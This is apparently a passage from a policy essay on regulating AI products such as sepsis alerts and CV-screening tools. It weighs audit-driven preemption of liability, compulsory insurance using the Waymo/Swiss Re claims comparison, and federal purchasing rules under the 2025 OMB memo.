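Making audits stricter could weaken liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a medical device's premarket approval blocks many lawsuits under state law. In 1996, the court had declined to give the same general effect to 510(k) clearance, a less demanding review. If Congress made AI developers pass a thorough audit, it would need to say whether patients could still sue afterwards. They should be able to, since an audit can miss a fault or rely on false information from the developer.

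### Insurance and purchasing rules

Compulsory insurance can work where accidents are visible and easy to attribute. An insurer knows when a self-driving car hits someone, and can charge a careless company more. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with claims against human drivers, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo. Waymo helped to write the study, but claims are harder to manipulate than laboratory test results. Missed sepsis cases and unfairly rejected job applications produce few claims, so insurance premiums would be a poor measure of the harm those products do.

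Buyers can also refuse products that haven't been audited. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, although agencies can grant waivers. Its examples include AI for medical diagnosis and patient risk, so the instruction applies to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs about 170 medical centres. If a buyer of that size demanded test results on new patients, the sepsis company would have a strong reason to produce them, and other hospitals could ask for the same report.

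Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, proposes a related arrangement in which developers disclose enough information for hospitals and insurers to evaluate algorithms alongside the FDA. This would add evidence from many settings. However, a small rural hospital may have nobody who can understand what developers disclose, and hospitals might repeat one another's work.

Purchasing rules are quicker to introduce than a new law and easier to correct, and a company that can't afford the audit can still sell elsewhere. This is also their main weakness, because a product that fails at one hospital group can be sold to a less careful one. They also depend on the buyer wanting to protect the people affected. A hospital usually wants the sepsis alert to find patients' infections, but an employer buying a CV-screening tool wants to fill vacancies cheaply and may not care how many good applicants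 the tool rejects.
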